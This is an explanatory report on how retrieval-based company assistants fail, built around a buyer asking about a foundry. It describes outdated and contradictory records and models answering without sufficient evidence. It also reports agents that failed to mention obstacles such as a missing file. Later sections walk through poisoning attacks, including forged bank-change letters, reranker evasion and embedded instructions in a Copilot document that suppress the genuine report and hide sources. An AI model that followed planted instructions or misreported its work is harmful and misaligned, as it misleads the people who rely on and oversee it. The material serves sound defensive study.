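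Putting a date on each document helps less than one would hope. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same dated statement twice, telling them once that today was a date when the statement was still valid and once that it was a later date, when it no longer was. Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the researchers included a sentence stating when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. So labelling a document "supplier list, March 2022" may do little to help the pump maker's assistant, but adding "finance replaced this list on 3 June 2024" could help a lot. However, the experiment used one-line statements, and a full document might contain other clues to its age.

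A model may label a document as outdated and then follow it. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded. But when the prompt told it to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without a document. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current statements as superseded, so its labels only partly distinguished outdated statements from current ones.

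The search won't reliably remove old versions. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a "30 days" policy and its "60 days" replacement match a question about the time limit almost equally well. Choosing the newest version isn't always right, because some questions are about an older one. A customer who bought a pump in 2019 may need the warranty terms from that year. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a user asks about version 2.0 of some software, and pages about versions 2.1 to 2.5 fill the top of the search results. Limiting the search to the right version improved ordinary retrieval by 21 to 47 points.

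Old versions accumulate because people upload revised documents without removing the earlier copies. Sediqin (2026), in *GVD*, sorted 120 enterprise documents into 59 families of related versions, or about two documents per family. The collection was used to test version-sorting software, so the ratio may not be typical of companies.

### Records that contradict each other

The search may also return both of Tarn's account numbers, one from finance's list and one from the old copy. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested models on stored memories that included both the original and revised versions of the same facts, using an ordinary keyword search. Qwen3-8B gave the old value 53% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 14% of the time.

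Ideally the assistant would report both numbers and let the buyer decide which is right. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using questions from the logs of working company systems in China. It gave 13 models 309 sets of documents that contradicted one another. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, pointed out the conflict in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 18.5%. All 13 did better on questions whose instructions said how to handle conflicts, but the researchers didn't assign those instructions at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

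Only 27 of the 309 conflicts occurred naturally. The models recognised these at about the same rate as the rest, which the researchers created because they found few natural ones in the logs. Such conflicts may therefore be fairly uncommon in search results, but a company's records can still disagree. If the search fetches the old supplier list and misses finance's, neither the assistant nor the buyer sees any conflict.

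Searching the records themselves for contradictions avoids this problem. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, built software that compares individual rules across a set of policies. They count two rules as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no action can satisfy both. They confirmed three contradictions in 43 personnel policies at the University of South Florida and two in 27 volumes of US Defense Department policy on civilian staff. Under one university rule, employees without permanent status can be dismissed at any time and have no right to file a grievance about it. Another rule lets those employees file a grievance if someone misapplies a regulation. If someone asks an AI assistant whether such an employee can challenge a dismissal, it could answer yes or no and cite a genuine rule either way.

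The real number of contradictions may well be higher than the five found in hundreds of pages. The researchers confirmed none in a local government's personnel policies, but when they planted contradictions there as a test, the software found only 55% to 59% of those that spanned two documents, depending on the model. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia, a much larger collection, conflict with something else in it. No comparable figure exists for a typical company.

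### When AI-written errors come back

An assistant can add to the bad records it works from. Suppose it writes a profile of Tarn that includes the closed account number, and the buyer saves the profile in the shared folder. The next search finds both the old supplier list and the new profile. A careful colleague who compares them may take their agreement as confirmation, even though the assistant copied the number from the list. This is an example of recursive pollution, in which an AI system's error enters the records and the system later retrieves it as evidence.

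Many AI agents automatically keep finished tasks in memory, so errors can be stored without anyone saving a file. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an incorrect record can spoil the agent's next task, which is then stored too. Agents that kept such errors soon performed worse than otherwise identical agents without them.

An agent can also turn an old error into a new general rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from reusing the error itself. For example, an agent might read several notes in which buyers approved Tarn without checking its audit, and conclude that regular suppliers don't need an audit check. Correcting the notes about Tarn would not remove that rule.

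How much harm a wrong record does depends heavily on what other evidence the agent has. In *MemDoctor* (2026), wrong values put into an agent's memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence for the right answer, but by only 10 when it did. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the bad record. *StateWise* (2026) found that deleting bad records reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed to finish the task.

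Something similar may be happening on the web, which many assistants also search. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave models web pages as sources and asked them questions such as which video games are the best of all time. Over many rounds, they turned the models' answers into articles, added these to the sources and asked again. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. One model-written article could be enough to start this process. In one group of 101 questions, the share with identical lists of names in every answer rose from 3% to 23% after the researchers replaced a single source with such an article. The models also cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would explain.

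Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, measured how varied the answers were, not whether they were right. They left out questions with one correct answer and added no new human-written pages during the simulations, which probably made the effect stronger than it would be in practice. Even so, in one simulation the game *Half-Life* went from appearing in every answer to appearing in none, although nobody had published anything against it. A sound foundry could disappear in the same way from the list a buyer asks for.

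AI-written sources can be accurate. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment at the search company Naver in which polished AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool being searched. More than 80% of the search results came from those pages, but the accuracy of the answers stayed about the same. A company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed that its assistant was relying on a narrower range of sources.

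## What does the system do when the fact it needs is missing?

If the inspector's report on the cracks in Tarn's housings is missing from the knowledge base, the assistant may still recommend Tarn, and every sentence of its answer may be true.

Ideally, the assistant would abstain, which means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. It could tell the buyer that it found last autumn's audit but no later inspection results. To do that, it has to detect that something is missing, and the search results are almost no help with that.

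### Why a search doesn't come back empty

A search by meaning always returns the closest passages it has, however little they help. If the system fetches eight passages and the inspection report isn't in the store, an email about delivery dates may take its place. As Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, this kind of search doesn't signal that something is missing, unlike a web cache, which stores copies of pages and reports a miss when someone requests a page it doesn't hold.

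A company can set a minimum score so that the search drops passages that aren't similar enough to the question. A minimum of 0.8 would remove the canteen menu, which scored 0 in the earlier example. But a summary of last autumn's audit is about Tarn, housings and defects, so it might score 0.9 and pass whether or not a newer report exists.

Citations don't reveal the gap either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial RAG products on 3,000 questions each. Excluding questions about deliberate gaps in the documents, it counted 64 wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai and 70 from Google's Gemini File Search. 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's came with retrieved sources.

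### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

A passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question. Whether it is sufficient is a separate matter, which Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined precisely. For a question Q and a set of retrieved passages C,

C is sufficient for Q if and only if C alone supports at least one plausible answer to Q.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example from the same research. The question is which laboratory housed room 404, the supposed origin of the "page not found" error code. A passage on what a 404 error means and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name the laboratory.

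Under this definition, evidence can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. The forged letter is sufficient evidence for a question about Tarn's bank account, because it contains an account number. Joren and colleagues defined it this way deliberately, since nobody has the right answer to compare with when a system is in use. Contradictory records can be insufficient even when one of them is right. If the search returns both finance's supplier list and the old copy, and nothing shows which is current, the passages don't settle the question.

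Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which evidence falls short:

- **Part of the question has no support.** Company policy requires a recent audit and no serious defect, but the passages cover only the audit.
- **The passages are on topic but contain no answer.** The search finds a page on how the quality department inspects housings, without any results.
- **The facts lie in several passages.** A report describes cracks in batch 318, and a delivery note shows that batch 318 came from Tarn. If the search misses the delivery note, nothing connects the cracks with Tarn.

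### How often models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand, 63 with sufficient evidence and 52 without. They then sorted the responses of five models into right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of responses in each category.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
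|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Some answers were right without sufficient evidence. The model may have learned the fact in training or guessed, and a random guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. The buyer's question about Tarn is also yes-or-no. If most of the pump maker's past approvals turned out well, an assistant that always recommended approval would do well in a test on them, even if it never found an inspection report.

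Chen and colleagues quote a starker result from Joren's research, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures are for one model, which Rashtchian and Juan identify as Gemma, not for language models in general. Joren's paper reports the no-context results for all the questions in a dataset, but the insufficient-context results only for questions whose context was insufficient. Those questions may have been harder to begin with, so the insufficient context may not account for the whole rise.

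Retrieval can also make a model less likely to abstain. When given documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) scored answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Across nine models, search raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained from about 54% to 48%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

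Some newer models abstain more often with retrieval than without it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions whose answers appear only on pages too recent for the search to reach. Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of these questions without retrieval and 71.3% with it. Without retrieval it tried to answer nearly every question, so retrieval could hardly have made it abstain less.

Another kind of response in *DeclineCraft* is more worrying for a company. With a single search, 13.8% of the responses to unanswerable questions rejected the premise of the question, although the newer pages contained an answer. At the pump maker, a buyer might similarly ask how serious the cracks in Tarn's housings are and be told that the housings have no cracks, when the assistant had only found no record of any.

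### Why an instruction to abstain doesn't always work

Developers can tell a model to abstain, but it may answer anyway. Chen and colleagues gave 12 models 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence. The highest rate came from a model with 135 million parameters, and the largest model had only 32 billion, so the experiment provides little evidence about the strongest models. Among the models tested, larger ones did not always abstain more often. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of these questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 48.7%.

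Models are much better at noticing that a fact is missing when the documents are plainly about something else. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), each question came with five irrelevant documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised that the answer was missing in more than 99% of cases, and GPT-5-nano did so in 94%. The passages in Chen's experiment were harder to reject because they often named the right people, places and events. A search of company records usually returns passages like Chen's, since the closest match to a question about Tarn is nearly always another document about Tarn.

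The product around the model probably matters too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* included 54 trials in which the documents had a deliberate gap. Gemini File Search answered in 53 of them, OpenAI's RAG product in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9. Gemini declined to answer only four times across all 3,000 questions.

Results for stronger models are scarcer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions with a lot of irrelevant material in the context. Both models' answers scored well, but they came mostly from training rather than from the documents. This can work for published science, but not for last month's inspection of Tarn's housings, which isn't in any model's training data.

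According to its developer, OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, OpenAI says, the model continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. The hard part is deciding which gaps are routine. A missing delivery date might be routine and a missing defect report isn't, but the software can fail to tell them apart because it has seen neither.

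Agents can also fail to report that information is missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the new models more often failed in two tests to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. If a purchasing agent with the same flaw couldn't open the defect register, it might compare suppliers without it and deliver a table that looks complete.

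### Questions that the documents partly answer

Buyers often ask several things at once, such as whether Tarn passed its audit, whether it has defects outstanding and how long delivery takes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested three-part questions when the reference material covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover, the rates fell to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

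This looks much better than the 40% or more in Chen's experiment, probably because the questions were different. Mohammadi chose parts that relied on clearly separate knowledge, which made each gap easy to identify. The test was also a small pilot, with 30 cases by one author.

The problem that remained after the added sentence was overstatement. A passage stating that most programmes require a certain English score led to an answer that the score was required. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, such additions affected 2% of the covered parts in Haiku's own answers and 8% in Llama's. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 17% and 19%. In the same way, an audit report on Tarn stating that most sampled housings passed could lead to an answer that "the housings passed", with a citation to the report.

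Documents can also cover a question at the wrong level of detail. The buyer may ask which grade of cast iron Tarn uses when the data sheet gives only "cast iron". *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this with drugs and diseases. Some pages named the exact disease that a drug treats, some named only the broader disease family, and some named neither. Qwen2.5-7B chose "not enough information" for 83.8% of questions when the page named neither, but for 55.3% when the page named only the family.

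Pages that named only the disease family cut abstention by 13.8 points across three models, after adjusting for how the models did without any page. About half of the extra answers were wrong. The researchers also edited individual pages to rule out other differences between them. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the exact disease with its family name than when they deleted the sentence. The models were therefore more likely to guess when given an accurate but vague sentence than when given no sentence at all. Using a larger model with 14 billion parameters didn't solve the problem, nor did an explicit instruction to abstain when the page named only a broad category.

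Rayeed and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which may encourage guessing. When they removed the options, no model named an exact disease from a page that gave only the disease family. The multiple-choice result may therefore matter less for an assistant that writes paragraphs than for an agent that has to choose a value from a drop-down list in a supplier database.

### Declining when the answer is there

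A company could make its assistant stricter about evidence, but it would then lose good answers. In Chen's experiment, Qwen3-14B had one of the lowest rates of answering without evidence, but it also refused 27.0% of the questions for which it had enough evidence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), one RAG set-up refused 21% to 33% of answerable questions, depending on the model. The models answered these questions better when they were given long stretches of the documents instead of passages selected by search.

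A failed search can also stop a model from using what it learned in training. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, found that a fixed search for five documents made three models less accurate than no search at all. When the search missed the right document, the two Qwen models treated the retrieved abstracts as authoritative and concluded that the information was unavailable. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

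The assistant should refuse to describe Tarn's defect record if the knowledge base has no document on it, but refusing to give the melting point of iron for the same reason would be a nuisance. The pump maker might therefore let the assistant answer general engineering questions from its training and require a document for any claim about a particular supplier.

### Checking the evidence before answering

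Separate software can also check whether the passages contain enough evidence before the model answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 examples used by Joren and colleagues. But blocking every answer with insufficient evidence would also discard some correct ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. Among the answers the system still gave, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

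A model's confidence is a less useful sign of a missing fact when the facts are private. Chen and colleagues ran tests with invented news events, which no model could have learned in training. Four methods that judged a generated answer did barely better than chance on these events, because the model was as confident without the deciding fact as with it.

Their own software, RINSE, reads only the question and the passages. It has one component for each way in which evidence falls short. One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, another looks for a piece of text that could be the answer, and a small language model reads several passages together. RINSE adjusts each result for the number of passages, puts the three on a common scale and adds them up:

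sufficiency score = coverage + possible answer + joint reading.

The researchers measured how often RINSE gave a sufficient set of passages a higher score than a matching insufficient set. Random scoring would average 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, and GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model, averaged 0.784 when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient.

The scoring puts GPT-6 Luna at a disadvantage because the model answered only yes or no. It often gave both sets in a pair the same label, and each tie counted as half a point. A model that tied on 40% of the pairs and got all the others right would score 0.80. On passages from real searches, the gap nearly closed, with RINSE scoring 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna 0.800. RINSE's clearer advantage is its short computing time, about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

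Ranking pairs is also easier than deciding about a single question. When Chen and colleagues put RINSE in front of the 12 models, the share of insufficient cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. Suppose the pump maker's staff ask 1,000 questions and the search finds enough evidence for 900. At these rates, the check would stop about 12 unsupported answers and about 70 supported ones. That trade-off might be acceptable for supplier approvals but not for questions about holiday entitlement.

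A system can also check whether it has enough information by identifying what is missing. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) had a model name the missing information five times, chose the most typical reply and had a second model look for that information in the text. On a set of questions built from BBC material, this method correctly judged whether the text was sufficient 78.8% of the time, against 63.9% for a direct yes-or-no question. It did worse than the direct question on two other datasets, and on one of them accuracy fell from 78.1% to 57.6%. Even so, "no inspection report since last autumn" is more useful to a buyer than "insufficient evidence", because the buyer then knows what to ask the quality department.

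### Why the record is missing

Researchers usually create gaps in the data by removing or swapping passages. In a company, the cause of a gap often affects which facts go missing.

A fact can also be missing because of access rights. If an assistant searches only the files that the user may open, a quality manager and a buyer can ask the same question about Tarn and get opposite answers. The assistant can't simply tell the buyer that a restricted report on Tarn exists, because that could reveal something confidential. It could state which folders it searched and refer the buyer to the quality department for questions about defects, whether or not such a report exists.

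Documents can also lose information when they are added to the knowledge base. A scanned report may be only a picture, with no text to search, or a table may lose its column headings. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared search methods on 51 questions about a document and found that conversion from PDF had damaged the evidence for two of them. Search failures were more common. With search by meaning, the model never received the necessary evidence for 13 questions. Staff may not suspect either problem, because the original file still opens normally.

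Some records are missing because they were never created. If the quality department hasn't inspected Tarn since March, a note that reads "no inspection since March" gives the search something to find. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained considerably more often when the retrieved documents indicated that the answer was unknown.

Missing totals can reverse a comparison. Suppose foundry A has 5 faults on record and foundry B has 1. An assistant that retrieves only the fault reports may recommend B. The number of inspections is in another file:

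A: 5 faults / 100 inspections = 5%
B: 1 fault / 10 inspections = 10%

B's fault rate is twice A's, even though B looks better on the raw count. But B's rate comes from only ten inspections. If its true rate were 5%, the same as A's, the chance of finding at least one fault in ten inspections would still be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A good answer would give both rates and suggest inspecting more of B's housings.

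More records won't help if something about a fault determines whether people record it. Inspectors might have checked B 14 times and found 5 faults, but settled 4 of them by telephone without filing a report. The records would then show 1 fault in 10 inspections, when the true result is 5 in 14, or 36%. If inspectors instead check B's deliveries only when the crates look damaged, 10% probably overstates B's fault rate. The assistant can't tell from the reports which situation applies, but an inspector could quickly explain how the department decides what to record.

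The same problem affects the past decisions a company uses for fine-tuning. The pump maker has delivery and fault records only for foundries it approved. It never learned how the rejected ones would have performed, so the data can't show whether its buyers were right to reject them.

### Gaps that an attacker creates

An attacker can hide a report without deleting it. If the assistant fetches eight passages, someone at Tarn could send the pump maker eight documents that match the question about defects more closely than the inspection report does. The inspection report would then rank ninth at best and never reach the model. Eight versions of last autumn's audit result would be enough, and every statement in them could be true.

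A planted text can also make an assistant refuse to answer. A rival of Tarn might get a notice into the shared folder saying that Tarn's records are under legal review and nobody should rely on them. The assistant may then decline to recommend Tarn, and a buyer in a hurry may choose another foundry. This is an attack on availability, because the true records are still in the store but the buyer can't get an answer from them. The attack is easier when a company has told its assistant to abstain whenever the evidence is in doubt. Staff are also unlikely to report it, because the refusal looks like appropriate caution.

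## How can one planted document change an answer?

A forged letter can send Tarn's deposit to a fraudster only if the search fetches it and the model then follows it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. An attack has to meet both, so

chance of success = chance that the search fetches the text × chance that the model follows it once fetched.

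The attack rarely succeeds if the search is unlikely to fetch the planted text or the text is unlikely to steer the model. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the question, the search fetched them every time, but the attack succeeded on 2% to 6% of questions because the texts contained no answer. Texts designed only to steer the model succeeded on 1% or 2% of questions because the search never fetched them.

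### Getting into the search results

Suppose the buyer asks which account should receive Tarn's deposit, and the assistant fetches only three passages. The scores in this table are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank without the letter | Rank with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged letter about Tarn's new account | 0.93 | – | 1 |
| Purchasing policy on deposits | 0.88 | 1 | 2 |
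| Email about Tarn's last deposit | 0.85 | 2 | 3 |
| Finance's supplier list, Tarn's row | 0.81 | 3 | 4 |
| Summary of last autumn's audit | 0.64 | 4 | 5 |

The letter pushes finance's row, which has the right account number, from third place to fourth, and only the top three results reach the model. The policy and the email contain no account number, so the model receives only the forged one.

The letter didn't need to rank first, because any score above 0.81 would have pushed out finance's row. A fraudster can write a text to match one particular question, whereas the clerk who typed the supplier list wasn't thinking about search. Planted texts can also be short. Zou and colleagues aimed for about 30 words, which will usually fit into a single passage when the software splits up documents.

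If finance's row had scored 0.90 instead, the model would have received both numbers, and the attack's success would have depended on which one it used.

### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public collections: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from several documents; and MS-MARCO, which uses web pages. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it in a store of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Seven other models gave it to between 88% and 98%.

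The researchers assumed that the attacker could not read the store or query the assistant's model. Writing each text took about two requests to GPT-4. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and most later work builds on it.

Five bad texts among millions could change an answer because the system read only five texts per question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the texts it fetched were planted. When the researchers made the system fetch more texts, it also fetched genuine ones, and the attack succeeded less often. The headline figures are therefore little evidence of what a model does when it receives true and false documents together.

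Later researchers planted only one document per question, which usually leaves some genuine passages in the context. The planted document must therefore be retrieved and also influence the answer more than those passages do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used an attack called CorruptRAG, whose texts claim that the correct answer is out of date. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, which writes a document covering every part of the question and adds a recent date and the backing of a respected institution.

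*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combined these ideas. Its planted documents state that the old answer used to be right, describe invented events that changed it, and list authorities that supposedly agree. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded, from the least to the most affected model.

| Attack | Models tested | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
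|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Four GPT models | 85–97 | 84–98 | 85–96 |
| AuthChain | Three GPT models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81 | 85–90 | 74–85 |
| ToxicRAG | Two Llama and two Qwen models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 86–91 | 74–80 | 61–63 |

These rows don't show which attack is strongest, because the models and stores differed. When Lu and colleagues ran all three attacks on their own system, ToxicRAG did best or tied for best with every model.

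A letter announcing a change of bank has the same features without any special technique. It mentions the old account, gives a reason for the change, and has a recent date and Tarn's letterhead. If the model also reads finance's row, the letter already explains why the two account numbers differ.

*One Shot Dominance* measured the effect of such signs of authority on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from its training. When half of the documents were correct, GPT-4o followed the false ones on 17.9% of questions if they were plain and 55.5% if they included invented endorsements. When three-quarters were correct, the figures were 2.5% and 46.1%. Adding correct documents almost eliminated the effect of plain false documents but was much less effective against endorsed ones.

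### How far to trust the success rates

ToxicRAG's highest figures come from very small stores. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues used 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted documents, one for each question. Nearly half of the passages the search fetched were planted, including some meant for other questions. A company's store would normally contain far more genuine text.

In the MS-MARCO test, which had 9,139 genuine passages, the search fetched a planted document for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. So when a planted document reached the model, the attack succeeded roughly nine times in ten. Most of the failed attacks failed because the search didn't fetch a planted document.

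*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a different single-document attack on much larger stores. With 8.8 million passages from MS-MARCO, the planted document was among the ten closest passages for 81.3% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 54.8%. With 361,000 passages from Natural Questions, the figures were 84.6% and 57.5%. A large store makes the attack somewhat harder, but one document can still succeed on more than half of the questions.

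A planted document can also mislead models that reason step by step before answering. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) places a false chain of reasoning in a single document and reports success rates up to 23% higher than those of earlier attacks.

Many of the models in these experiments are small or several years old, so newer ones might resist planted documents better. But GPT-5.5 did badly on the medical questions in the earlier tests of outdated documents, and no model's training is likely to include Tarn's account number.

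The number of correct documents matters more than the size of the store. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on one system, which used GPT-4o-mini by default. They made two larger versions of each of five public collections by adding texts with the correct answers. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of questions in the original Natural Questions collection, 11% with a moderate number of extra correct texts, and 3% with many more. The success rate of the stronger of two CorruptRAG versions fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

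Judging by the benchmark's retrieval scores, the researchers seem to have planted about five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG, so a single document might have succeeded even less often. The attacks failed mainly because correct texts displaced the planted ones in the search results. When the number of correct texts was highest, the search returned almost none of the texts planted by the weaker version of CorruptRAG, and that version never succeeded.

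Adding correct documents gave less protection in the CorruptRAG study. A single CorruptRAG text still succeeded on about 80% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, down from 95% or more, while the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%. The two studies probably differ because more of the planted texts still reached the model in the CorruptRAG study.

The pump maker may have dozens of documents with Tarn's correct account number, since Tarn prints it on every invoice. If the assistant searches the invoices, it could retrieve them instead of the forged letter. But if it retrieves the letter too, the claim that Tarn has changed banks makes every invoice look out of date. Other facts, such as the result of a single inspection, may appear in only one correct document.

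Some defences work much better than others. In the benchmark, two filters that look for unusual text changed the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer by no more than two percentage points on the Natural Questions dataset. Planted texts usually read like ordinary writing. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other checks, cut the success rate to between 3% and 6%, but the system then answered only about 70% of the questions correctly. All ten models tested were vulnerable, though Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest.

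Many company systems already include a reranker, a second model that rereads the search's best candidates alongside the question and keeps the most relevant. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a reranker stopped many older attacks, even though it hadn't been trained to recognise them. The success rate of one version of CorruptRAG, with five planted texts per question, fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. Part of the effect came from an extra step. The researchers added the question to every candidate, which removed the advantage the planted texts had from already containing it.

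The same researchers then designed an attack to get past the reranker. With one planted document per question, it succeeded on 58.6% of questions in Natural Questions and 31.6% in MS-MARCO. The attacker needs access to the reranker or a similar public model to tailor the document. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that older attacks that copy the question into the planted text are easy to filter out. Their own attack hides the false material among harmless content. A system that blocks most known attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to new ones.

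### A false report in Microsoft's Copilot

Most of these experiments used systems that researchers had built from public questions and documents. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In its scenario, a regional manager at an invented company writes a report showing that jacket sales have risen. A saleswoman who wants to harm the business shares a second report, in which sales have fallen and the company is closing its operations in the region.

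The false report alone didn't work. When the sales director asked about jacket sales, Copilot described both reports and linked to each, so the director had good reason to suspect that one was wrong. This is only one example, though, and models missed most such conflicts in the earlier tests of contradictory company records.

The attack worked when the saleswoman's document also contained text telling Copilot to prefer it to other documents. Copilot then left out the genuine report. Other instructions made Copilot answer without naming a source, which removed the director's easiest way of checking. The researchers also found that a document could still affect answers after someone had deleted it. The saleswoman only had to share one of her own files and needed no access to the director's other files.

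Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. It can be powerful, but instructions are easier to spot than false statements. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a language model used as a detector caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's false statements. A forged letter that only states a new account number has nothing in it for such a detector to find, because genuine suppliers send letters like it.

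The Copilot tests date from 2024, and Microsoft may since have changed how the product handles embedded instructions. The access problem, however, doesn't depend on the model. If an employee can share a file with a colleague whose assistant searches shared files, the employee can add text that the assistant may retrieve.

### Does the attacker need to know the question?

The main objection to these experiments is that they give the attacker too much knowledge and access. The researchers usually pick a question, write a document for it and put the document straight into the store. A real attacker may not know what people will ask, or may have no way to add a document. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether a real system would allow this.

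The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues reworded their questions, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 79% to 93% of them. Rewording changed AuthChain's success rate by at most six percentage points. Search by meaning is meant to cope with different wording, which helps attackers as well as staff.

Earlier conversation makes more difference. After three rounds of related discussion, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. The researchers suggest that the discussion may have supplied evidence for the right answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found that attacks worked less well in conversations, which they attribute to software that rewrites the question using the earlier messages. Neither effect protects a buyer who opens a new chat and asks only for Tarn's account number.

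Business questions are often easy to predict. A manufacturer asks every supplier about bank details, audits, prices and delivery times, so anyone who has sold to one knows what it will ask. A fraudster can be fairly sure that someone will look up Tarn's account before paying a deposit, but would find it much harder to guess that a buyer will ask which of three foundries best suits a new seawater pump.

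Some attacks target any question on a topic, such as every request that mentions a certain supplier. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 describe attacks that don't rely on a fixed set of questions known in advance. That count includes attacks that extract private data, so it overstates how many could change an answer about Tarn. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers in the review deal with these broader attacks.

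### Who can write to the knowledge base?

The stronger part of the objection is the difficulty of getting a document into the store. If the assistant took bank details only from finance's supplier list, and only two people in finance could edit that list, a forged letter in a shared folder would have no effect. *One Shot Dominance* names private stores with strict access controls as a setting that still needs testing, so its success rates shouldn't be applied to finance's list.

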